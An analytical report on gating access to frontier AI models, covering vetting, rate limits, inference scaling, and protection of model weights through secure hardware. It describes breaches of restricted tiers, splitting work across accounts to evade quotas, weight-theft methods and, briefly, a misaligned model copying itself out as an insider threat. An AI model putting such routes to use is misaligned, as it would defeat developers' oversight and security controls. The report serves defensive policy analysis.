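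A thief can trick a user into typing a password and a one-time code into a fake website. Phishing-resistant sign-in prevents this, for example by using a hardware security key that responds only to the genuine site. Anthropic requires such sign-in for its higher tiers and extends the requirement to Defense Access on 15 December. OpenAI has required it since June for individuals who have access to its most permissive models, and lets organisations attest that their own sign-in system provides the same protection.

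OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, so a thief with a valid key would still need to send requests through the customer's network. OpenAI verifies the customer's security setup before allowing access to the model. This is stronger than an attestation, which depends on the customer knowing its own systems and describing them honestly.

OpenAI exempts selected partners from its ban on serving outside customers. In August it began allowing companies including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike to build its cyber models into security products and client services, Axios reported. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products as long as customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but it does not yet accept them for products that let customers write their own prompts. These arrangements let people who could never pass the vetting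 themselves benefit from restricted models, but the developer has to trust the partner to know its customers.

### What an identity check cannot show

OpenAI describes its approach as "strong KYC", short for "know your customer", a term from banking. Banks check a customer's identity and then monitor transactions, because a customer with a genuine passport may still launder money. AI developers have the same problem, since an identity check reveals little about what a person will do with the model. The check still makes it harder for a banned user to reapply under a false name, and it helps investigators know whom to look for.

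Evidence of professional work doesn't prove that an applicant can be trusted. A credit for finding a software flaw shows skill, which a dangerous attacker would also have. A client reference for a security tester is more informative because it shows that someone trusted the tester with a real system, but the tester may behave differently on the next job.

OpenAI wrote in May that to widen access it would need more confidence about who was using a model, what systems they were targeting and whether they had permission. A passport helps only to establish who the user is. A model given a server's address often cannot verify that the user owns the server. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that they authorise every test, but their confirmation is a promise about future conduct.

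An organisation's approval is even weaker evidence that each employee can be trusted. The developer may check the administrator who applies, but it relies on the employer to screen everyone else. A tester may become disgruntled or take a bribe, and someone who changes jobs may keep a working account if nobody removes it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a study for the defence think tank RUSI based on work with 39 experts. It lists stolen credentials and access that persists among seven security risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed frontier models, before or after release. Evaluators often have deeper access than customers, but both risks apply to any shared system.

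### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The best-documented breach of a restricted tier happened on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed where the model was hosted, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training services company. They were still using the model two weeks later, according to a Bloomberg report that Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed.

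The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The reports describe people using the hosted model rather than copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

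Better vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have prevented this, because the group got access through a contractor. The model would have been harder to reach if requests had been blocked when they came from outside an approved network or from an account without its own permission. The incident is a good argument for the technical conditions both companies now impose, and for applying them to contractors as strictly as to customers.

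Lindner thought a leak was inevitable, and that every new member made one more likely. He also claimed that if a Discord group had got in, China must have too, but he offered no evidence for this. His argument about numbers is sounder. Suppose that each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing their access or losing it to a thief, independently of the others. With 3,000 users, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 26%:

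1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

In an invented example with 30,000 users, the chance that at least one account ends up in the wrong hands is about 95%, so a developer that admits thousands of people has to assume this will happen. Anthropic reduced the risk, but did not remove it, by limiting access to 40 organisations. This also excluded most defenders.

Thieves already trade in ordinary AI accounts. Google's threat researchers found criminals selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. The report does not mention accounts on which the model refuses fewer requests.

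An attacker can take over a customer's account through a flaw in the developer's own services, even if the customer has made no mistake. In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron used Claude to break into OpenAI's community forum, which ran on another company's software. From there they could get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The researchers were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI for a reward, and they also hoped to gain access to one of its less restricted cyber models. A hardware key protects sign-in, but it may not help if an attacker can take over an account through a connected service.

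### Refusals and appeals

Neither Anthropic's guide for applicants nor OpenAI's help page for Daybreak gives the company's rejection rate or error rate. In July, Anthropic said in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it would occasionally turn away eligible applicants, and it offered a form for appeals.

By December that section was gone. Anthropic now tells unsuccessful applicants that they can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Reapplying is quick and suits someone who sent the wrong document or applied from the wrong account. But an applicant who thinks Anthropic misjudged good evidence needs a different reviewer, and Anthropic does not promise one in the guide. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

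Early applicants had to work out the criteria themselves. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter's guess, based on the people admitted so far, was that Anthropic was looking for public work linked to a particular organisation, such as published research, conference talks or credited discoveries. If so, the process was fast for established researchers but probably harder for skilled newcomers and people whose employers keep their work secret.

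Anthropic has since answered much of this criticism by listing acceptable evidence, including a route for small companies without accreditation, but meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval. In October, Anthropic also named some reasons for refusal that applicants could not fix with better paperwork. It considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, given where a dangerous tool might end up, but they count against some honest defenders because of their location or their customers.

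OpenAI promised in April to use "clear, objective criteria" and to automate its checks over time, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. Its criteria for Daybreak only partly fulfil that promise. Two reviewers could easily agree on whether a passport is genuine but disagree about whether an applicant would strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Some vagueness may be justified, because an impostor could use an exact checklist to prepare a convincing application. An independent appeal would not create this risk, because a second reviewer can examine a decision without publishing the checklist.

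## Limits on how much of a model each user can run

Developers limit how much of a model each customer can run, as well as which version they get. Anthropic and OpenAI set their published limits mainly to share out scarce computing power, protect their services from abuse and control customers' bills. The limits slow down anyone who needs an enormous amount of output. But even on OpenAI's lowest paid tier, they allow a run as long as those in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's test network.

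### How developers enforce capacity limits

A hosted model runs only when the developer's servers accept a request, so the developer can count requests and refuse any that exceed the customer's allowance. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes separate allowances for requests, tokens read and tokens written. Each allowance refills continuously up to a maximum, and a customer who uses one up gets an error and has to wait. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar system. Both companies set limits for a whole organisation, so its employees and programs share them.

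| Limit | How the developer enforces it | Example from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Servers turn away further requests until the allowance refills | 4,000 to 13,000 for Claude Fable 5.2, depending on the tier |
| Tokens per minute or day | The same method, counting text instead of requests | 1 million to 40 million a minute for GPT-6 Astra |
| Context length, or how much text the model can handle at once | The service rejects longer inputs | 1.05 million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, including up to 128,000 of output |
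| Length of an unattended task | The task stops when the customer's allowance or budget runs out | Anthropic pauses API use until the next month once a customer reaches its spending cap |
| Number of parallel agents | A limit on how fast a customer can start them | 300 creation requests a minute for Claude Managed Agents |
| Speed | A separate allowance or a higher price for faster answers | Fast mode costs twice as much for GPT-6 Astra |
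| Total compute for a tier | Monthly spending caps, or one allowance for several models | Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 share an allowance |

Context length does little to limit long tasks, because a model can summarise its earlier work and carry on. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models worked for up to 30 million tokens per attempt by replacing the earlier part of the record of their work with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.

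The limit on starting agents is also loose. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a customer sending 300 creation requests a minute could start that many within minutes. Token allowances are a tighter limit for customers who run their own agents through the ordinary API, because all the agents share one allowance. If each agent reads 10,000 new tokens a minute, the lowest standard allowance for Fable 5.2 supports 50 agents and the highest supports 400.

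Over a month, the spending cap restricts use more than the per-minute limit does. OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra is 10 dollars per million input tokens. An organisation on the lowest paid tier can spend 500 dollars a month, which buys 50 million input tokens. At the permitted rate of 1 million tokens a minute, it would reach that cap in 50 minutes. On the highest standard tier, the cap is 200,000 dollars a month and the limit is 40 million tokens a minute, so a customer running at full speed would reach the cap in a little over eight hours.

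Customers can reach that highest tier cheaply, because OpenAI moves an organisation up automatically once it has bought 500 dollars of credit in total. Anthropic's standard tiers cap monthly spending at 500, 1,000 and 200,000 dollars. Its largest customers negotiate their own limits and have no monthly cap.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell speed as an extra. OpenAI charges double for fast mode and half price for work that can wait. Anthropic offers fast mode on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to customers who already have access to those models, without a separate application.

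### Token limits as numbers of readers

A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 333 tokens, since a token is about three quarters of a word:

250 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 333

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) recorded the limits that AI companies published in May 2026. Anthropic's lowest tier then allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute, as much as 90 people could read in that time. By late November, the company had renamed its tiers and raised the lowest standard limits considerably.

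| Tier | Model | Tokens a minute | Equivalent number of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier in May | Not specified | 30,000 | 90 |
| Anthropic, Start | Claude Fable 5.2 | 500,000 | 1,500 |
| Anthropic, Start | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 million | 6,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 million | 12,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 million | 30,000 |
| OpenAI, Build | GPT-6 Astra | 1 million | 3,000 |
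| OpenAI, Grow | GPT-6 Astra | 40 million | 120,000 |

New Anthropic customers may start below these levels until they build up a history. The Anthropic figures cover only what the model reads. On the Start tier, Fable 5.2 can also write up to 100,000 tokens a minute, or about 75,000 words.

The comparison shows the scale of the limits but not how much useful work they allow. An agent typically rereads the record of its own work at every step, so much of its reading is repetition. Anthropic's limits exclude text its servers have stored from an earlier request. If 80% of a customer's input comes from this store, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute lets the model process 10 million.

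### Whether the published limits are safety measures

Current limits on how much each user can run are mostly not based on how capable the model is. Anthropic says its limits are meant to mitigate misuse, manage capacity, prevent accidental overspending and share resources fairly. OpenAI gives similar reasons. Its example of misuse is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it, which would harm the service whatever the model's abilities.

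OpenAI's usage limits depend mainly on how much the customer has paid. Safety limits would depend instead on how dangerous a model is or how far the developer trusts the customer. OpenAI sets the same limits for its Astra, Sol and Terra models, although it gives GPT-6.2 Astra a higher risk rating than GPT-6.2 Sol for AI self-improvement.

Anthropic's limits have also followed its supply of chips. It raised them in May 2026 after gaining computing capacity, although its models were no safer than before. Anthropic had been rationing access, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, before it agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* then announced that the company was doubling subscribers' five-hour limits on Claude Code and raising API limits for its Opus models.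 Anthropic also stopped reducing some subscribers' allowances at busy times, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic raises Claude Code and Opus API rate limits*.

On Anthropic's Start tier, users can send Fable 5.2 only a quarter as many tokens a minute as they can send the less capable Opus 5.5. The lower limit could reflect caution, or Fable could need more chips for each token. The second explanation fits Anthropic's concern about capacity when it launched Fable 5.

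A few limits have a safety purpose. For example, Anthropic caps the size of vetted security teams, though this limits the number of people rather than the amount of computing. OpenAI advises companies that build products on its API to cap each user's consumption to protect against "automated and high-volume misuse". It suggests cutting off users who exceed the cap or having a person review them. OpenAI leaves this decision to the companies.

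Developers already have the technology to set stricter limits, so a government that wanted lower quotas would not have to wait for it. Ansari sorted twenty ways of governing AI at the point of use into three groups: monitoring what a model does, verifying the evidence, and enforcing rules. Rate limiting is one of the seven enforcement methods. It gets the highest of four readiness ratings, "currently deployable", because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all use it commercially. The rating does not mean that rate limiting would stop a determined attacker. It is also largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the twenty methods and agreed on five. Still, the rating is plausible for rate limits because developers change them routinely.

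### Why more computing makes a model more capable

A quota on text matters more because a model that fails at a task can sometimes succeed if it works for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that capability increasingly depends on how much computing a model uses while it works. For years, developers had improved models mainly by spending more on training, but OpenAI also improved the answers of its reasoning model o1 by letting it think for longer.

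Ord offered a rule of thumb for comparing the two, measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, ten times more inference improves performance about as much as five times more training. A model trained with 10²⁴ calculations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷. Laws that use training compute to identify dangerous models would miss it. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and Ansari points out that this threshold doesn't count inference.

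Ord concluded that if each task took 100 times more inference, a developer could run only 1% as many tasks at once, because it has a fixed number of chips when it finishes a model. Ord also concluded that the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers time to study them before they transformed the economy. Someone who stole a model's weights would still have to pay to run it. Customers with more money would get better answers, which had not been true when everyone paid about a dollar a day for the same assistant.

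The argument depends on additional inference compute continuing to improve a model's results. Ord acknowledged that many techniques reached a plateau beyond which more compute was useless. Later measurements show that, for some tasks, the plateau now comes at much higher levels of compute.

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular reported tests of models on cybersecurity tasks with unusually large token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

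AISI later estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the strongest models. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and none completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a separate test, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

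AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises fairly regularly with the length of the task. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The estimate comes only from cybersecurity and programming tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

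Extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit, and much less when feedback is poor. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Capacity limits are therefore more relevant to hacking than to medical advice.

The published quotas are high enough to allow the larger budgets in AISI's tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the Zero Energy network cost 168 dollars, so the monthly cap of 500 dollars on OpenAI's lowest paid tier would cover two such runs, and the cap on the highest standard tier would cover more than 1,000. Safeguards, rather than the quota, would stop subscribers from getting the same result.

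At least for hacking, these costs also weaken Ord's hope that expensive inference would provide more time. That run cost roughly 11 dollars an hour over about 15 hours, far less than a security specialist earns.

### How repeated attempts add up

Instead of working on a task for longer, a user can try it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

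1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 50 attempts will produce at least one success about 40% of the time, and 1,000 attempts almost always will.

The formula also shows that a quota makes a large difference only if it keeps the number of attempts low compared with the number needed for one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, cutting the number of attempts from 50 to 25 reduces the chance of at least one success from about 40% to 22%. Cutting it from 1,000 to 500 reduces the chance only from nearly 100% to about 99%. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, even 1,000 attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of producing a success, and halving them would halve that chance.

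Real attempts are often not independent, because a model may lack a piece of knowledge and fail every time for the same reason. If a model always solves one of 100 tasks and never solves the other 99, its average success rate is 1%, but 1,000 attempts at each task still solve only one. McFadyen and colleagues had to allow for this when they let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. To prevent pointless loops, they ended a run once another model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent.

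Attempts can also build on each other. A model that learns why its last exploit failed can correct the next one, so it may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. Several separate attempts are therefore not always a good substitute for one long one. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting computing among parallel attempts worked best on questions that a model could answer without tools, and worst on tasks such as programming, where it had to keep track of a changing environment.

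An attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy for an exploit, which either gives access to the target or doesn't. It is much harder for a new pathogen design, because checking each one could take weeks in a laboratory. Laboratory testing would then limit the number of attempts more than any token quota could. Attempts against a real network are also limited, since a defender may notice the first few and block the rest.

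### Which harms a quota hinders

Quotas can hinder people who need volume, such as those running mass campaigns, searching large amounts of software for flaws, or copying a model by collecting its answers. GPT-6 Astra costs 50 dollars per million tokens written. At that price, a monthly cap of 500 dollars would let a fraudster generate about 33,000 personalised messages of 300 tokens each, while a cap of 200,000 dollars would allow about 13 million. The lower cap is a real obstacle to a nationwide campaign, but the fraudster could switch to a cheaper or downloadable model, since writing such messages does not require the strongest model.

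Quotas do little when a single answer is enough to enable harm. If a person building a biological weapon lacks one laboratory step, the missing instructions might fit in a few hundred tokens, which any usable quota would allow. Refusals, classifiers and vetting have to prevent that kind of harm.

Hacking falls between these cases. Finding an exploit may take tens of millions of tokens, but once someone has a working one, they can use it repeatedly without asking the model again. A quota can therefore delay the discovery but does not limit use of the exploit afterwards.

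### Users who spread work across accounts

Both companies set quotas by organisation, so an attacker can get a larger total quota by posing as several organisations. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and Ansari lists it among the threats to controls on inference. With 20 accounts on OpenAI's lowest paid tier, an attacker could spend 10,000 dollars a month instead of 500. But an attacker would have little need for extra accounts, because a single account can reach the 200,000-dollar cap cheaply.

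Splitting work across accounts is effective for repeated attempts, since each account can make some of them. It can also work for one long task, because a model that can continue from a summary of its earlier work can probably do so on another account.

An attacker can also use several providers. Amazon and Google offer Claude models through their own clouds and set their own quotas. An attacker who uses up one company's quota can move to another company, or split a job among models from different developers. Each company sees only its own part of the work unless the companies exchange records.

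Developers have some countermeasures. Anthropic's lower starting limits make large numbers of new accounts less useful. OpenAI limits how quickly use can grow. Its rule of thumb is that customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute should increase their use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million takes about two and a half hours. This protects the servers from a sudden surge and could give monitors time to notice one, but it would barely delay a patient attacker.

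Ansari judged rate limits adequate against two types of adversary and only partly effective against four. The limits should work better in the vetted tiers than on anonymous accounts, because an attacker needs a separate identity and a convincing record for each vetted account. A quota on a vetted organisation therefore comes closer to limiting the people behind it.

### The cost to honest heavy users

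Heavy use of a model is poor evidence of bad intent. Defenders may need more computing than attackers, because a defender has to check all of an organisation's software, while an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender missed. If both have the same quota, it may be enough for an attacker to find that flaw but too little for a defender to check everything.

In September 2026, a user complained in a thread title on OpenAI's community forum that a security scan had used up a weekly Codex allowance in about 44 minutes. The scan had divided its work among many agents. Another thread title was a complaint about a weekly limit that lasted eight hours. Nobody has verified these individual complaints, and they don't show how many users have the same problem. The first is still a plausible example of how quotas hinder defensive work.

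Researchers who test models also need large token budgets. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to change a judgement about how dangerous it is. An outside tester with a low quota would see only the lower rate.

Customers can ask both companies for more capacity, but when money decides who gets it, a large bank will get it more easily than a small hospital. Developers could reduce this problem by raising quotas for vetted defenders, regardless of how much they spend. Vetting would then determine how much of a model someone can run as well as what the model will do for them.

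### Proposals to cap the strongest systems

To set a quota for safety, a developer could measure how a model's success rate at a dangerous task rises with its budget, then choose a limit at which success is still rare. AISI's tests show that this can be measured. But the quota would have to apply to each task, and a developer can't easily tell from a stream of requests where one task ends and another begins. The quota would also cut off long, harmless projects. A developer could avoid some of these problems by applying the quota only to requests that its classifiers flag as security work.

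Developers would soon need to lower any such quota. AISI found that newer models often solve the same task with fewer tokens and gain more from a large budget. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models can handle doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens per task, compared with every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A developer that relied on tests with small token budgets would underestimate how quickly its quota was becoming too high.

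Anthony Aguirre proposed much broader caps in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). He wants governments to limit the total computing behind any AI output, including training, to 10²⁷ calculations, and the rate at which a system runs to 10²⁰ calculations a second. Both numbers are starting points that governments could adjust. A connected group of models would count as one system, so a developer could not avoid the caps by dividing the work among agents that communicate. Chips would help enforce the limits, for example by stopping a model when its licence to run expires.

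These caps are meant to prevent superintelligence and would not affect ordinary customers. By Aguirre's estimate, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform 10¹⁸ calculations a second, so his speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 of them. Models have broken into AISI's test networks on budgets of a few hundred dollars at most. A cap high enough to permit most useful work would also permit those attacks.

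Aguirre favors limiting computing because regulators can measure it far more easily than intelligence, and because only a few companies make the necessary chips. He concedes that computing is an imperfect proxy for capability. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the caps, and computing might eventually stop being a useful measure.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published limits include no comparable safety cap. Neither company's rate-limit page ties a quota to a capability threshold, and both let customers pay to run the companies' strongest models faster.

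## Secure hardware and the protection of model weights

Quotas, classifiers and identity checks only restrict people who have to send their requests to the developer's servers. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without these limits.

The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have been much harder to end if the group had taken the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, relays Anthropic's account of what appears to be the same incident. In that account, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. Nobody accessed the weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

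### What developers have to protect, and from whom

The software that serves a model needs protection too, because it applies the safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people, vetted only by outside companies, generated some 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. This was a mistake, but an intruder who could change such a setting could remove a tier's safeguards without copying the weights.

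Administrator accounts are a third target. Someone who controls the right account may be able to copy the weights, approve altered software or give a stranger access to a restricted model.

The protection that model weights need depends on the attacker. In 2024 the think tank RAND defined five security levels for model weights, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises as follows.

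| Level | Attacks that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions, though RAND's wording is only that a developer could plausibly claim this |

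The last two levels mainly concern attacks by states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an SL5 attack as comparable to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who might spend years on it with a budget of up to 1 billion dollars. The draft standard also counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but its first version contains no defences specific to that threat.

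### The security levels that developers have reached

Leading developers appear to be at about SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of internal models. This is one commentator's judgement rather than an audit, but it fits what Anthropic has disclosed about its own security.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, under a standard called ASL-3, to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes protection against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. This protection does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently withstand those attackers.

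The same report lists ten controls on the weights. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, requires two people to approve access to the weights, and makes holders of privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version, without identifying which six. That may keep useful details from attackers, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

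Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends a higher level, SL4, for the industry and requires protection against insider threats, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That requirement is somewhat at odds with a risk report that leaves out sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework also recommends security levels up to roughly SL4, reserving the highest for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement.

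Tiered deployment makes weight security more important. In the August report, Anthropic argues that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make the legitimate routes to an unrestricted model harder. Stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A developer that tightens access without improving security may therefore push its most capable adversaries towards theft.

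### Isolated networks and slow connections

The SL5 draft comes from a nonprofit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force recommends keeping the weights in enclaves, small groups of machines inside a network with no outside connection. Only approved and signed software could run there. Each enclave would occupy a single building, built to US government standards for rooms that hold secret material.

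The enclave's connection to the rest of the network would be deliberately slow. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

At 1 megabit a second, the same theft would take about 93 days. The connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough to serve 600 people at 50 tokens a second each. Text answers are much smaller than the weights, so a speed limit hinders theft far more than ordinary use.

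An attacker inside the enclave could still try to smuggle out pieces of the weights disguised as answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking that outputs come from the model. The goal is to increase the time needed for covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, as a step from SL3 to SL4.

The task force designed the SL5 network for training, research and internal deployment. A model with no outside connection cannot answer customers' requests, so a developer that wants to sell the same model has to accept weaker isolation. Thiergart and colleagues expect frontier models to become more valuable for automating research than for serving customers, which would make the loss of customer access easier to accept.

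In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototype isolated environments and run real workloads in them to see how much productivity it would lose. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. The roadmap includes no figure for the lost productivity. Anthropic did not focus on matching physical security in the prototype, and it declines to promise any particular level of protection against future attackers.

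### How confidential computing works

Encryption protects weights in storage, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them before using them. An administrator or intruder who controls the machine could then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read.

The manufacturer first builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature. The developer encrypts the stored weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate system.

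Before the chip can get the weights, it has to prove what software it is running, a process called attestation. It calculates a fingerprint of the software, signs it with its secret key and sends the result to the developer's key system. The key system checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. Changing even one line of the software produces a different fingerprint.

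If everything matches, the key system sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected environment can read, and the chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory. Users' requests and the model's answers travel encrypted. An administrator of the machine can switch it off but should not be able to read the weights.

Attestation can protect safeguards as well as model weights. If the approved software includes the classifiers for a public tier, a server on which someone has removed them will produce the wrong fingerprint and will not receive the key that decrypts the weights. Vetted customers could use servers running a different approved version. The developer would still have to control who can approve versions, because a single dishonest approval would let altered software receive the key.

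Chips with these features are already on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Nvidia's H100, which has built-in keys, signed start-up software and attestation. But Ansari's sources found that Nvidia's protection did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which the largest models need. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would cover such jobs.

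The later Blackwell chips still fall short of the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell depends on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who defeats that processor may also defeat the protection. They want AI chips that can block access on their own. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this.

Confidential computing slows a model down because encrypting and decrypting data take time. The delay arises mainly when data moves into, out of or between chips, and much less while a chip calculates with weights already in its memory. A model that fits on one chip should therefore lose less speed than one spread across dozens. If the protection made a service 5% slower, the developer would need about 5% more chips to serve the same customers. That is affordable for a small restricted tier but expensive for a public service already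 short of capacity.

The protected environments have known weaknesses. An attacker may be able to infer secrets through side channels, such as a chip's power use or the time its operations take. Someone can also disturb the chip, for example by changing its voltage, to cause errors that reveal secrets. Researchers repeatedly found such flaws in Intel's SGX, an earlier protected environment. If cryptography built into a chip becomes obsolete, the owner may have to replace the chip.

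Attestation also cannot show that approved software is safe. An intruder might combine several permitted operations to extract the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues say current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

Despite these weaknesses, security specialists regard the technology as a priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a specialised, tamper-proof module for holding weights, which does not yet exist, ranked eighth.

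### Models on cloud and government machines

Confidential computing is most useful when the developer does not own the machine. When Amazon and Google host Claude, for example, their own staff maintain the buildings and equipment. With ordinary encryption, Anthropic has to trust the cloud company not to read the weights from memory. Attestation reduces the need for that trust, but the commercial security guarantees for AI chips exclude physical attacks, so the developer still depends on the cloud company's guards, staff and repair procedures.

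An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how its models would meet its security criteria in a partner's environment, even if the partner had different safeguards. It also treated data centre employees as outsiders rather than as part of Anthropic's insider risk programme, so Anthropic would see less of what they do than of what its own staff do.

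Each additional location gives attackers another place to target. Anthropic warns in its August report that the security of new computing capacity varies between providers. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building its own and running more of its systems directly on rented hardware. A developer that owns a data centre has more control over it but is also responsible for the fences, locks and staff checks.

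On AWS GovCloud, Anthropic still decides which American public bodies may use Mythos 5.2, while Amazon controls the machines and who operates them. On a government network with no outside connection, the developer would have much less control because it could not monitor requests, add a classifier or close an account remotely. It would have to rely on the agency to honor its contract by installing updates, reporting misuse and deleting old versions.

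An expiring licence could restore some of this control, because the model would stop unless the developer renewed it. But a defence ministry would have good reason to refuse software that a private company could switch off during a crisis. The ministry might accept an expiry date if it could renew the licence itself, but then the developer would no longer control renewal.

Outside testers may also need more than an API. Hurel and colleagues distinguish testers who can only send requests from those who can inspect the weights, and list model theft as a risk. They recommend giving each tester only the access the job requires, for a limited time. Letting testers work on the developer's protected machines would fit this advice better than sending them a copy of the weights.

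### Limits that chips could enforce

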